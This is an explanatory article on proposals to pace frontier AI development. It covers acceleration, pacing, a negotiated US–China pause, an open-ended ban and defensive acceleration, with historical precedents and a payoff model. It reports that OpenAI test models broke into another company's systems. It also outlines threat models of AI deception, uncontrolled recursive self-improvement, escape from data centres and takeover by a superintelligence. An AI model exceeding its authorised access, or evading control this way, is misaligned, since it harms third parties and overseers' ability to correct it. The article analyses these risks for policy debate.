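# Pacing Technology and Choosing Among Alternative Futures

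## What it means to pace a technology

Pacing a technology means deliberately limiting how fast it advances, without stopping it. The question of pace comes up when a technology could bring great benefits but also cause irreversible harm, and someone proposes to change its speed. A government, a company or the public then has to decide whether the technology arriving earlier or later would lead to a better future.

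The present dispute centres on artificial intelligence. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, described both the benefits and the dangers of the technology. He believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. The dangers he lists include losing control of AI systems, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and serious economic disruption. Slowing development would allow more time to prevent these harms, but people who are ill now would wait longer for cures.

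### Ways of changing the speed

"Slower" in a proposal for pacing means slower than the technology would otherwise have advanced, which may still be faster than last year. According to the Brazilian magazine Exame's *Podemos perder o controle para a IA se corrida superar segurança* (2026), Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in September 2026 that pace does not mean stop. He added that progress would remain fast but ought to be slower than it could be. Amodei likewise rules out halting the training of AI models. He wants companies to take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they have done so.

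The meaning of pacing also depends on which speed people have in mind. CNA's *Altman tells staff OpenAI is open to slowing AI development* reports that an Anthropic spokesperson talked on 10 September 2026 about the pace of releasing new AI tools. Two days later Amodei wrote about the pace at which companies improve what their models can do. A company that held back its products for a year while its researchers carried on at full speed would have slowed its releases but not its technology.

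A pause is a halt to a defined kind of development, either for a fixed time or until a stated condition is met. The best-known proposal for a fixed-length pause is the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter that asked for six months. The same institute's Statement on Superintelligence, from autumn 2025, calls for no development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and strong public support. Its sponsors call this a prohibition, but it is also a pause because it would end once those conditions were met. Short pauses can also pace a technology by lowering the average speed of development without ending it. For example, OpenAI stopped much of its model development for two weeks in August 2026 and then resumed.

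Acceleration means trying to make a technology arrive sooner, or opposing measures that would delay it. Funding a laboratory and campaigning against a licensing law can therefore both count as acceleration. People who write about AI also use the word to mean that progress is speeding up, whether or not anyone wants it to. OpenAI used it that way in July 2026, when it warned that "AI acceleration" might one day require the world to slow down.

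Differential technological development means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, so that the protective ones arrive first. This doesn't require delaying the dangerous ones. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the idea, and Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues later developed it in an academic paper. They considered calling it "responsible innovation sequencing", which is clumsier but makes the aim of a better order of arrival obvious.

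### Three things "slower" can mean

People who ask for a technology to slow down may want developments to come in a particular order, to happen more gradually, or to happen later. The Effective Altruism Forum post *“Slower tech development” can be about ordering, gradualness, or distance from now* distinguishes these three aims.

Suppose biologists are developing a soil microbe that supplies nitrogen to any crop. It would make fertiliser unnecessary, but it would spread from field to field and nobody could remove it. Another team is working on a remedy, a virus that kills only this microbe. If no one intervenes, the microbe appears at full strength in year 10, with no weaker version before it, and the remedy follows in year 12.

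| | Weaker strains in the fields | Full-strength microbe | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | none | year 10 | year 12 |
| Different order | none | year 10 | year 8 |
| More gradual change | years 4, 6 and 8 | year 10 | year 12 |
| Later date | none | year 20 | year 22 |

A government can change only the order by giving more money to the team working on the remedy. The microbe still arrives in year 10 and all at once, but farmers already have a defence against it.

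To change only how gradually the microbe arrives, regulators allow early field trials of weak strains: first one that dies after a season, then one that survives the winter, then one that reaches the neighbouring field. The full-strength microbe comes no later than before, and for two years there is still no remedy. But by then people have watched weaker strains for six years and have a fair idea of what to expect.

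The last row shows the effect of a general cut in research funding. Both teams are delayed by ten years, so the order is as bad as before and the jump just as sudden. Whether the delay helps depends on what changes in the meantime, such as new rules on releasing organisms, better inspection, or more trust between neighbouring countries. If none of that develops, the world goes without the microbe's benefits for ten more years and is no safer.

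In practice these changes tend to come together. If the government delays the microbe by three years and leaves the other team alone, the remedy arrives first, so the delay also improves the order. The forum post treats a later date as a rough proxy for a better order because a longer wait makes the protective work more likely to finish first. The proxy fails when the slowdown delays the protective work just as much.

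The distinction matters because each aim calls for different measures. Someone who cares about order will fund the remedy, or try to slow work on the microbe whenever the remedy falls behind. Someone who cares about gradualness will try to make sudden jumps visible and persuade developers to slow down after a breakthrough. Only someone who wants a later date as such has reason to slow the whole field. A better order guards against a danger that somebody has already identified, while extra years are a less precise defence but leave time for work that nobody has yet planned.

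One reader of the post matched the three meanings to examples from biotechnology. For order, the example was cheap desktop machines that print DNA, which should come after good systems for screening DNA orders. For gradualness, it was gene drives, which spread a genetic change through a wild population and call for slow, closely watched release. For a later date, it was heritable editing of human embryos, where the reader's case was for waiting until society has had time to develop norms.

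### The vocabulary of the AI dispute

Frontier AI means the most capable AI systems in existence at a given time. In March 2023 the frontier was GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, and the open letter of that month used it as its threshold. A limit fixed at GPT-4's level would by now cover many ordinary systems, while a limit on "the frontier" always covers only the few most capable ones.

Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run AI. Because compute can keep improving during a delay, the delay can make change less gradual. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a blogger's account of a 2023 debate about pausing AI, gives the standard example. Companies stop training large models for six months, but chip makers keep improving their chips. When the halt ends, every company trains on the better hardware at once, and progress that would have come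 in small steps comes in one leap. The stored-up potential for this leap is called a compute overhang. Its actual size would depend on whether the halt also restrains the supply of chips.

Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. If each generation builds the next faster than people could, the pace of progress comes to depend on the AI systems themselves, and the people in charge may have less time to react at each step. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that this process had begun across the industry. It raises concerns about alignment, the work of making an AI system's goals and behaviour match its developers' intentions, because a flaw in one generation could pass into the next before anyone noticed.

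AGI, short for artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual work. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds them. Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains that an executive order on 29 September 2026 directed the US government to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" wherever the law allows. In official US documents since then, the phrase may refer to ordinary software.

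An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Amodei fears that AI agents could soon seize much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Societies recover from losses of that size, so such a disaster would not be existential unless it led to something worse.

### From a six-month pause to calls for pacing

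The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, published its open letter on 22 March 2023. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted a public, verifiable pause that included all the key actors, and they asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, which outside auditors would enforce. In *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute added that the request did not cover AI research as a whole or products already on the market.

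More than 31,000 people have signed the pause letter. MIT Technology Review's *What's changed since the "pause AI" letter six months ago?* (2023) names Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio among them. Amodei and Altman did not sign, and the laboratories did not pause. Researchers and activists debated the subject that September but could not agree on what "pause" meant. The institute's Statement on Superintelligence followed two years later and has over 134,000 signatures.

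The dispute took its present form in the summer of 2026. In June Anthropic published research on recursive self-improvement. In July OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. On 28 July employees of the leading laboratories issued a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". In it they asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, lists Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signatories. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 names at first, and by 2 August Willison (2026) put the number at 1,324. Mowshowitz noticed that the drafters had avoided the older words "pause", "slowdown" and "shutdown",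 which made it easier for people with different views to sign.

The chief executives followed within weeks:

- On 29 July Altman said that he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).
- On 8 September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and publicly accused Anthropic and OpenAI, both former employers, of gambling with people's lives. That same week Altman told staff that OpenAI might slow down together with other laboratories, as Ghaffary and Metz, in *OpenAI open to slowing cutting-edge AI, CEO Sam Altman tells staff*, reported.
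- On 12 September Amodei published his essay. The Indian Express recorded support from Altman, from Musk and from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.
- In late September the White House released a voluntary accord on safety checks, which President Trump and technology executives signed.
- On 30 November Amodei proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). On the same day Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which they asked for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people.

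### The questions a decision has to answer

People who agree on the word "pacing" still have most of the decision to make. Anyone choosing a speed, or judging someone else's choice, needs to answer the following questions.

1. Which options are there? Many courses lie between full speed and a ban, and two people who both want to "slow down" may want incompatible things.
2. Can anyone change the pace? If only the most careful developers slow down, the technology may arrive at much the same time from someone else.
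3. What does extra time buy, and what does it cost?
4. Whose lives count? A delay may cost the lives of people who are ill today and protect people who would otherwise never be born.
5. How should anyone rank the outcomes, when one future has more wealth in total and another leaves fewer people badly off?
6. What if the forecasts fail? Nobody has watched a superintelligence arrive before, and the estimates behind the earlier answers could be badly wrong.
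7. Whom should the decision-makers consult, and at what point can those people still change the result?
8. Which rule should put the choice into practice? Somebody has to write down what triggers a slowdown, who checks it and what ends it.

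## Setting out the options, from acceleration to a ban

The five main proposals in the AI dispute are acceleration, pacing, a negotiated temporary pause, a ban with no end date, and faster development of defensive technology. Their supporters disagree about what to limit, for how long and on whose authority. Much of that disagreement comes from different beliefs about how soon superintelligence could arrive and whether anyone could control it.

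### Acceleration

People who favour acceleration want no limit on how capable AI may become. Developers and investors would set the speed, and courts would deal with any harm under existing law.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made the case for acceleration in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* in October 2023. He argued that technology is the only lasting source of growth, which in turn makes people's lives better. He cited the economist William Nordhaus, who estimated that innovators keep only about 2 per cent of the value their technologies create, with the rest going to everyone else. Andreessen also argued that if AI can cure diseases, delaying it will lead to preventable deaths, which he likened to murder. An online movement called effective accelerationism had been making a similar case since 2022.

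By 2026 competition with China had become the main argument in Washington against slowing down. If the United States slows down and China doesn't, the same systems may still be built, but under a rival government's control. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that on 13 September, the day after Amodei's essay appeared, President Trump told reporters that "whoever wins with AI wins". He accepted that some guardrails were possible but named none. He also wrote that the government already has enough criminal and regulatory power over AI companies, according to NDTV Profit's *'Traitors, Beware': Trump Blasts AI Critics, Dismisses Anthropic CEO's Call For Slowdown*.

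His administration's policy had been more mixed than these remarks suggest. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) describes two directives from June 2026 that signalled more caution about advanced models while still aiming to speed up adoption of AI.

David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, relied on liability law instead. In a post that appears in The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, he told companies frightened by their own models to slow down on their own and stop asking for permission. They already have a selfish reason to be careful, because a company whose product enables a damaging cyberattack could face enormous claims.

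Accelerationists also distrust the warnings. *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (The Blaze, 2026) cites GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI at first held back in 2019, when Amodei was its research director, for fear that people would use it to produce fake news and spam. No disaster followed the model's release, and it now looks primitive.

Critics reply that liability comes too late for the worst cases. In *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, published in The New Indian Express, the policy analyst Aditya Sinha accepts liability as the right tool but points out that it works only after the damage is done. The agents in the Hugging Face incident harmed an outside company, so OpenAI's customers had little reason of their own to punish OpenAI. A court also can't collect more than a company owns, so most of the damage from the largest catastrophes would go uncompensated.

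The argument from competition with China depends on what the race is for. Beall (2025) told a committee of the US House of Representatives that the United States is in two races with China, one for commercial dominance and one to superintelligence. Winning the commercial race brings markets and military strength, but winning the race to superintelligence brings nothing if the winner cannot control what it has built.

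The United States also has some room to slow down without falling behind China. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* put the American advantage in compute at about tenfold in late 2025, which corresponds to a lead of one to two years. Modest safety rules would use up very little of that lead, but a unilateral halt of several years would use up all of it.

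Accelerationists can still answer that delay is certain to do harm, while the catastrophe is only a forecast. Even Amodei concedes that the Hugging Face incident hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage.

### Pacing

Supporters of pacing expect many of the same benefits but think that safety work is falling behind. The staff letter of July 2026 contains the most modest version of their case. The signatories wrote that leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then outgrow anyone's ability to understand or control them. Competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone. Society may therefore need "the option to buy time" but lacks the technical and political tools to do so.

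The signatories wanted those tools first, and did not propose a speed limit or a date for one. Dean Ball of OpenAI signed without knowing whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, because he thought it negligent to have no plan for one.

Support varied between companies. Mowshowitz reproduces a count from the evening of 28 July, which used staff totals from LinkedIn. About 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3 per cent at OpenAI and 1.9 per cent at Google and its laboratory DeepMind. These shares are small, but the signatories include chief scientists and heads of safety. Signing is evidence that someone wants the option of slowing down, but only weak evidence of whether they would slow down now.

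Amodei went further in September and called for an actual slowdown. He feared recursive self-improvement and a repeat of the Hugging Face incident by more capable agents.

He also explained that he had seen little sense in a pause in 2023 because the models of that time could not act coherently on their own or deceive people to any significant degree. He compared studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn much more about what goes wrong from today's models, and he believes an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

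His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that its employees have. The evaluators, from organisations such as the testing nonprofit METR, check whether the company keeps its safety commitments and report incidents. Anthropic has committed itself to this step whether or not others follow.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need government support, because competition law may forbid rivals to make such agreements.
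3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, China above all, so far as they can verify compliance. Sinha describes four levels of agreement, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause.

Under Amodei's plan, companies would make the first decisions and governments would gradually take over. He prefers regulation because it also binds companies that refuse to cooperate. But laws take time to pass, so he wants companies to start setting standards voluntarily, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports. The plan has no end date because its purpose is to keep capabilities and safety in balance.

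Many critics object to who would be in charge of the pacing. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that an unregulated race for market share is likely to produce the worst outcomes, but doesn't want the industry to police itself. Anthropic was ahead in that race and preparing to go public when its chief executive proposed slowing the race down. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* goes further and predicts a cartel, because large companies can afford compliance costs that new ones could not. Sacks calls this regulatory capture, in which an industry obtains rules that serve its own interests.

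Amodei's evaluators would not fully resolve these critics' concerns. As Sinha observes, a bank examiner works for the regulator, whereas a company would invite these evaluators in and contract with them. The American Conservative adds that METR receives funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. METR says it takes no money from AI companies.

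Sinha notes, however, that the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in March 2026, which is hard to reconcile with the company having captured its regulators. A law requiring evaluators whom the government appoints and pays would answer much of the objection, but large companies could still bear the cost more easily than small ones.

Pacing also requires somebody to measure speed. On the podcast ChinaTalk, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that nobody can measure the frontier, though he still preferred "pacing" to "pause". Measurement is even harder when governments are involved. Amodei's model for a speed limit on recursive self-improvement is SALT, the American and Soviet talks that capped nuclear missiles. Sinha replies that governments can count missiles by satellite, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where an AI is answering users'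 questions.

### A negotiated temporary pause

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, doubts that an extra year or two would be enough and thinks that making the risk very small would take many years (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so the slowdown probably has to include China.

The group set out how this might work in July 2026. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a year-by-year scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The researchers call it Plan A because they are recommending it and not predicting it. It runs roughly as follows:

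1. Governments declare where their computing facilities are, and the whole world stops training new models. People can go on using existing ones.
2. The United States and China take joint control of the supply of new chips and trace the old ones. The researchers estimate that inspectors could find 98.5 per cent of them. The chips go to data centres that both countries can inspect.
3. Training resumes under a shared ceiling on capability, which both countries raise at the same rate. Companies must publish their algorithms but not the trained models themselves.
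4. In the mid-2030s development stops again, at systems about as able as the best human experts. These systems work on alignment inside data centres designed to prevent their escape.
5. When people are confident that they have solved alignment, around 2040 in the scenario, development continues towards superintelligence.

Plan A therefore contains two pauses with a period of pacing between them. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a contributor to the scenario, argues that the world should resume training before it has solved alignment because waiting has its own dangers. Treaties break down. The START agreements on nuclear weapons held for a few decades, and the nuclear deal with Iran for barely two years. China or the United States might be hiding the missing 1.5 per cent of chips, which the researchers estimate could produce a dangerous system after somewhat more than a decade.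 Better chips and algorithms would also reduce the hardware needed to train such a system, until inspectors could no longer find it. Meanwhile the world would face nuclear war and engineered pandemics without the help that advanced AI might give.

The researchers think China might agree because it is behind and would prefer a verified tie to losing. To discourage cheating, each country would build its new data centres where the other could seize them, with China's in Canada and America's in Mongolia. A government that broke the agreement would have to destroy its own computers or lose them.

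The scenario makes the demanding political assumption that American leaders make only good choices while everyone else behaves as they normally would. The researchers give Plan A, or something like it, a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, reports that he sees about a 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe even if Plan A happens.

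Building more data centres during the slowdown is another risk. If the agreement collapsed and the computers survived, the race would restart with far more compute than before. According to *A short summary of AI 2040*, the co-author Thomas Larsen accepts this and thinks the expansion is worthwhile only if secret projects are a serious danger, inspections work, and the threat to destroy the data centres is reliable. Otherwise, it would be better to keep the world's computing capacity small.

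Others have suggested simpler agreements. Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* proposes that the United States and China limit how many gigawatts of new data centres they build. This limit would be crude, but it could still cause a significant delay because recursive self-improvement needs so much extra computing capacity. Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser, has also proposed a freeze with China.

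### A ban with no end date

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want governments to stop the development of more capable AI and set no date for resuming it. They gave their reasons in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

Engineers train a modern AI system by adjusting billions of numbers until its behaviour scores well, rather than writing its goals line by line. A system can score well and still acquire aims that its developers never intended. A superintelligence with such aims would use the world's resources for itself, and people would die because they need the same resources or because they might interfere. Engineers usually learn from their failures, but nobody would survive the first serious failure of this kind to learn from it.

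Researchers at the same institute turned this position into a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). A coalition led by the United States and China would limit how much computation anyone could use to train a model. It would track AI chips, check what their owners do with them, and prohibit research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement easier to evade. People could keep using today's safe applications. The researchers think this would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, though advances in AI could weaken it.

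The title includes the word "premature" because Yudkowsky and Soares want to prevent superintelligence only until people know how to build it safely. They hope that increasing human intelligence might one day help. Their ban is therefore a conditional pause, like the one in the Statement on Superintelligence, but nobody knows when the condition could be met.

The mathematician Olle Häggström argues against half-measures by describing a car in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, whose driver knows there is a precipice but not where it is. He likens Amodei's first essay to a proposal to slow from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour, when the driver ought to stop. After Amodei offered a 14-day waiting period in November, Häggström changed the proposed speed from 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026).

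Amodei would dispute Häggström's picture of driving through fog toward an edge. He wrote in November that the size of the danger depends on how people build AI, and he expects research on current models to show where the hazards are. On this view, slower development would help to reduce the uncertainty. The disagreement is partly about whether researchers can learn enough in time to avoid the hazards.

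The AI Futures Project fears that a full stop, which it calls Plan S, could collapse within about ten years even if it were well run, leading to another dangerous race. Supporters can reply that a treaty need not be permanent. The AI Futures Project's preferred version of a stop is a halt for several years while governments work out how to resume safely.

The choice between Plan A and Plan S depends partly on whether an agreement would hold for a long time, and whether more capable systems, early in the agreement, would help researchers make AI safe. A stable agreement favours Plan S, as do systems that are unhelpful or dangerous. The case for Plan A is stronger if the agreement is unstable or the systems are safe and useful.

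A ban also gives up the benefits of future models. The loss would be smaller than it sounds, because people have barely begun to use existing models. In the interview summary, even a freeze at today's capabilities leads to changes on the scale of the internet over 20 years. But a freeze might not bring the cures that Andreessen and Amodei hope for.

### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wanted to reduce the danger without putting anyone in charge of progress. In the essay *My techno-optimism* (November 2023), he proposed speeding up technologies that make defence easier than attack. He called this form of differential technological development "d/acc", where the d can stand for defensive, decentralised or democratic.

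Buterin's examples of defensive technology include vaccines and air filters against pandemics, software with mathematical proofs of its security, and tools that help the public judge disputed claims. Governments, charities and companies can fund these technologies without an agreement with China, and the technologies would be useful even if superintelligence never arrived. Buterin also worried that a body powerful enough to halt AI everywhere could itself become a danger, and developing defensive technology doesn't require such a body.

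Nobody knows whether defence would work against a superintelligence. An air filter stops an engineered virus, but a system much cleverer than its opponents could look for a weakness they had not defended. Defences might also arrive too late if AI research speeds up faster than the rest of science.

In *d/acc: one year later* (January 2025), Buterin suggested adding liability for harm from AI to his programme of acceleration. If that proved too weak, he would add a way to cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two, so the programme could end in a temporary pause. Large AI chips would need fresh authorisation every week from several international bodies and would stop working without it.

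### Comparing the options

| Option | What it limits | Until when | Who decides | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceleration | No limit on capability | Does not apply | Developers and investors, with courts acting after any harm | The worst harms may be irreversible |
| Pacing | The rate at which capabilities improve | No fixed date; while safety work needs time to keep up | Companies at first, then governments | Incumbents may benefit, and speed is hard to measure |
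| Plan A | Training, then a rising ceiling on capability | About 2040 in the scenario | The United States and China jointly | The agreement may fail or never happen |
| Ban with no end date | Large training runs and research towards superintelligence | Until people can build it safely | A coalition led by the United States and China | It may collapse, and it delays benefits |
| Defensive acceleration | Nothing at first | Does not apply | Anyone who funds or builds defences | Defences may fail or come too late |

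The word "pause" can refer to several of these options, and an argument against one may not apply to another. In his November essay, Amodei called pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. That is a good reason for the United States not to stop alone for several years, but a much weaker reason to reject a halt that China also observes and inspectors can verify. Amodei's own plan includes a full pause of that kind as its highest level of agreement with China.

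Lifland wants something in between. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, before China has agreed to anything, to gain time and show that the United States is serious. The China objection does apply to those first months, so a critic has to ask how long they would last and how much of the American lead they would use up.

The same confusion affects the staff letter. Mowshowitz complained that many opponents attacked it as a demand to slow down at once. Someone can think a slowdown today would be a mistake and still want the means to carry one out later.

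Comparisons also go wrong when people assume the alternative is safe. The hosts of ChinaTalk discussed how an eighteen-month pause would delay cancer cures. The delay would be a full eighteen months only if, without the pause, the cures would have arrived on schedule and no disaster would have happened first. Supporters of a pause can make the opposite mistake by counting the dangers of advanced AI but leaving out the wars and pandemics that could happen during the pause.

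Kokotajlo estimates that Plan A carries a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe. Whether that is acceptable depends on the risk of the alternative. If an uncontrolled race carried a 40 per cent chance, to take an illustrative figure, Plan A would remove more than half of the danger. If the race carried only a 10 per cent chance, Plan A would be more dangerous and would also delay the benefits. The summary of *AI 2040* answers three of the seven problems it lists by arguing that the status quo is worse. That may be right, but it will persuade only readers who already think the present race is very dangerous.

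If Plan A has a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening, its supporters need to consider what their efforts would lead to if it doesn't. One possibility is an American slowdown that China ignores. If negotiations fail, Lifland's Plan B is for American companies to resume development as slowly as they can without losing to China, while the United States tries to slow China down.

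## Checking whether the pace can be changed at all

Each of these options assumes that people can influence when a technology arrives. Even accelerationists assume this, since they would have no reason to campaign against delay if delay were impossible. Many people believe instead that nobody can change when AI will arrive.

### "It will be built eventually"

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and that societies adapt to whatever it brings. Its best evidence is simultaneous invention. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for a telephone at the US Patent Office on the same day in 1876. If Bell had given up, the world would probably have had telephones at about the same time.

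Bostrom's technological completion conjecture, a more careful version of the idea, is that unless people effectively stop doing science and engineering, they will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. The conjecture could be false in two ways. A technology might be physically possible but too hard for anyone ever to build, or people might continue research in general but never build a particular technology, which is what a permanent ban on superintelligence would require.

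Even if the conjecture is true, it doesn't specify when a technology will arrive. Bostrom pointed out in *Superintelligence* (2014) that the timing can still matter, as can who develops the technology and in what circumstances. In the case of nuclear fission, Enrico Fermi bombarded uranium with neutrons in Rome in 1934 and probably split atoms without realising it. Chemists in Berlin found the evidence of fission only in December 1938. Somebody was almost certain to discover it eventually, but if Fermi had recognised it in 1934, governments would have had five years of peace in which to work on a bomb, and Nazi Germany might have had one during the war.

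The AI Futures Project thinks about superintelligence in the same way. Its researchers believe that people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

Even if someone else will build it anyway, one developer stopping therefore delays the technology until the next developer gets there. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If so, a company that stops alone can hold back the frontier by months at most, and a longer delay would require its rivals to stop too.

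### Technologies that slowed down

Biologists halted part of their own field in July 1974. Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genes from different organisms. They feared that bacteria carrying tumour-virus genes or new resistance to antibiotics might escape and infect people. The moratorium was voluntary, and as far as anyone knows every laboratory observed it. It ended in February 1975, when some 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules that were stricter for more dangerous experiments. Those rules held up some research on tumour viruses for several more years, but the field as a whole lost little time, and by 1978 scientists had engineered bacteria to make human insulin.

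The 2023 pause letter asked for something similar, a halt of about six months while experts wrote safety rules. But Berg appealed to a small number of laboratories that relied mostly on public grants and had nothing to sell yet. A field that young is easy to stop, but nobody knows much about its dangers, a problem known as the Collingridge dilemma. The rules came under strain as soon as laboratories had something valuable to compete for. In 1977 a San Francisco team racing to clone the insulin gene used a carrier molecule that the US National Institutes of Health had not yet approved, and later destroyed the clones.

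The Montreal Protocol of 1987 withdrew an invention already in use rather than delaying a new one. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the ozone layer. Governments first agreed to halve production by 1998, then tightened the schedule so that rich countries had to stop by 1996 and developing countries by 2010. Members restricted trade in CFCs with countries that hadn't joined, and rich members paid for poorer ones to convert their factories. A 1997 study for the Canadian government estimated that the protocol would cost 235 billion dollars worldwide up to 2060 and bring benefits worth about twice that, not counting lives saved. Some factories in eastern China violated the ban after 2012, and scientists detected the violations by measuring the air.

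*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) cites the economist Scott Barrett's explanation that environmental treaties work when their terms make it worthwhile for each country to join and comply. The Montreal Protocol did this, and it involved only a few manufacturers, much as an AI agreement would. The big difference is that chemical companies had substitutes to sell, while an AI company that gives up a more capable model has nothing else that would earn as much.

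Nuclear non-proliferation has lasted longest. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons during the 1970s. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970, and today nine countries have nuclear weapons. International inspectors check civilian nuclear plants, exporters restrict the sale of sensitive equipment, and the United States protects allies that could have built their own bombs. The harms include permanent inequality between the countries with nuclear weapons and the rest, as well as sanctions and war. The American government justified its 2003 invasion of Iraq partly by citing a nuclear programme that turned out not to exist. The treaty also failed to stop North Korea, which withdrew in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

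Like nuclear weapons, AI offers a military advantage and depends on scarce materials that inspectors can count, chips for AI and enriched uranium or plutonium for weapons. But chips have countless peaceful uses, and the treaty limited how many countries had the bomb without stopping the nuclear powers from improving their weapons. The world's stockpile reached about 70,000 warheads in 1986. Supporters of pacing want to slow the leading countries, so the arms control talks between Washington and Moscow are a closer precedent. Gan notes that American officials who assessed the START treaty separated three tasks: gathering information, judging how much a violation matters, and responding in time.

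Nobody planned the slowdown of nuclear power. American utilities cancelled orders for more than 100 reactors in the 1970s and 1980s, and the national regulator approved no new ones between 1979 and 2012. Construction had become slow and expensive, interest rates were high, and demand for electricity was growing less than expected. Safety rules became stricter and public opposition grew, especially after the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986. Meanwhile, France built more than 50 reactors and came to rely on them for most of its electricity.

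Countries that did without reactors burned more coal and gas. Germany decided in 2011 to close its remaining reactors, and the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2019 that the extra air pollution was killing about 1,100 people a year.

Nuclear power shows that a useful commercial technology can slow down for decades without any treaty. Data centres, like reactors, need land, power and permits. But a country that gave up frontier AI might give its rivals a decisive advantage, which giving up reactors did not do because coal could supply the same electricity.

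### Why competitors race when all would prefer to slow down

Gan describes the problem using two countries, each of which can pause or advance. The first number in each cell is country A's payoff and the second is country B's.

| | B pauses | B advances |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| A advances | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

Gan built these numbers from assumptions about what governments want. Survival is worth 1 to each country, and sole control of advanced AI is worth another 4, which the two split equally if both pause or both advance. The chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both advance. Advancing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. If both pause, each country has a 90 per cent chance of getting 3, and subtracting 0.2 leaves an expected payoff of 2.5.

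If B pauses, A gets 2.5 by pausing and 3.2 by advancing. If B advances, A gets 0.6 by pausing and 1.0 by advancing. A does better by advancing either way, and so does B. In this prisoner's dilemma, both advance and get 1.0 each, although each would get 2.5 if both paused.

Companies face similar incentives. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* describes how a company that holds back for a week gives its rivals a week to win over customers, investors and researchers. In 2025 OpenAI wrote into its safety framework that it might relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them.

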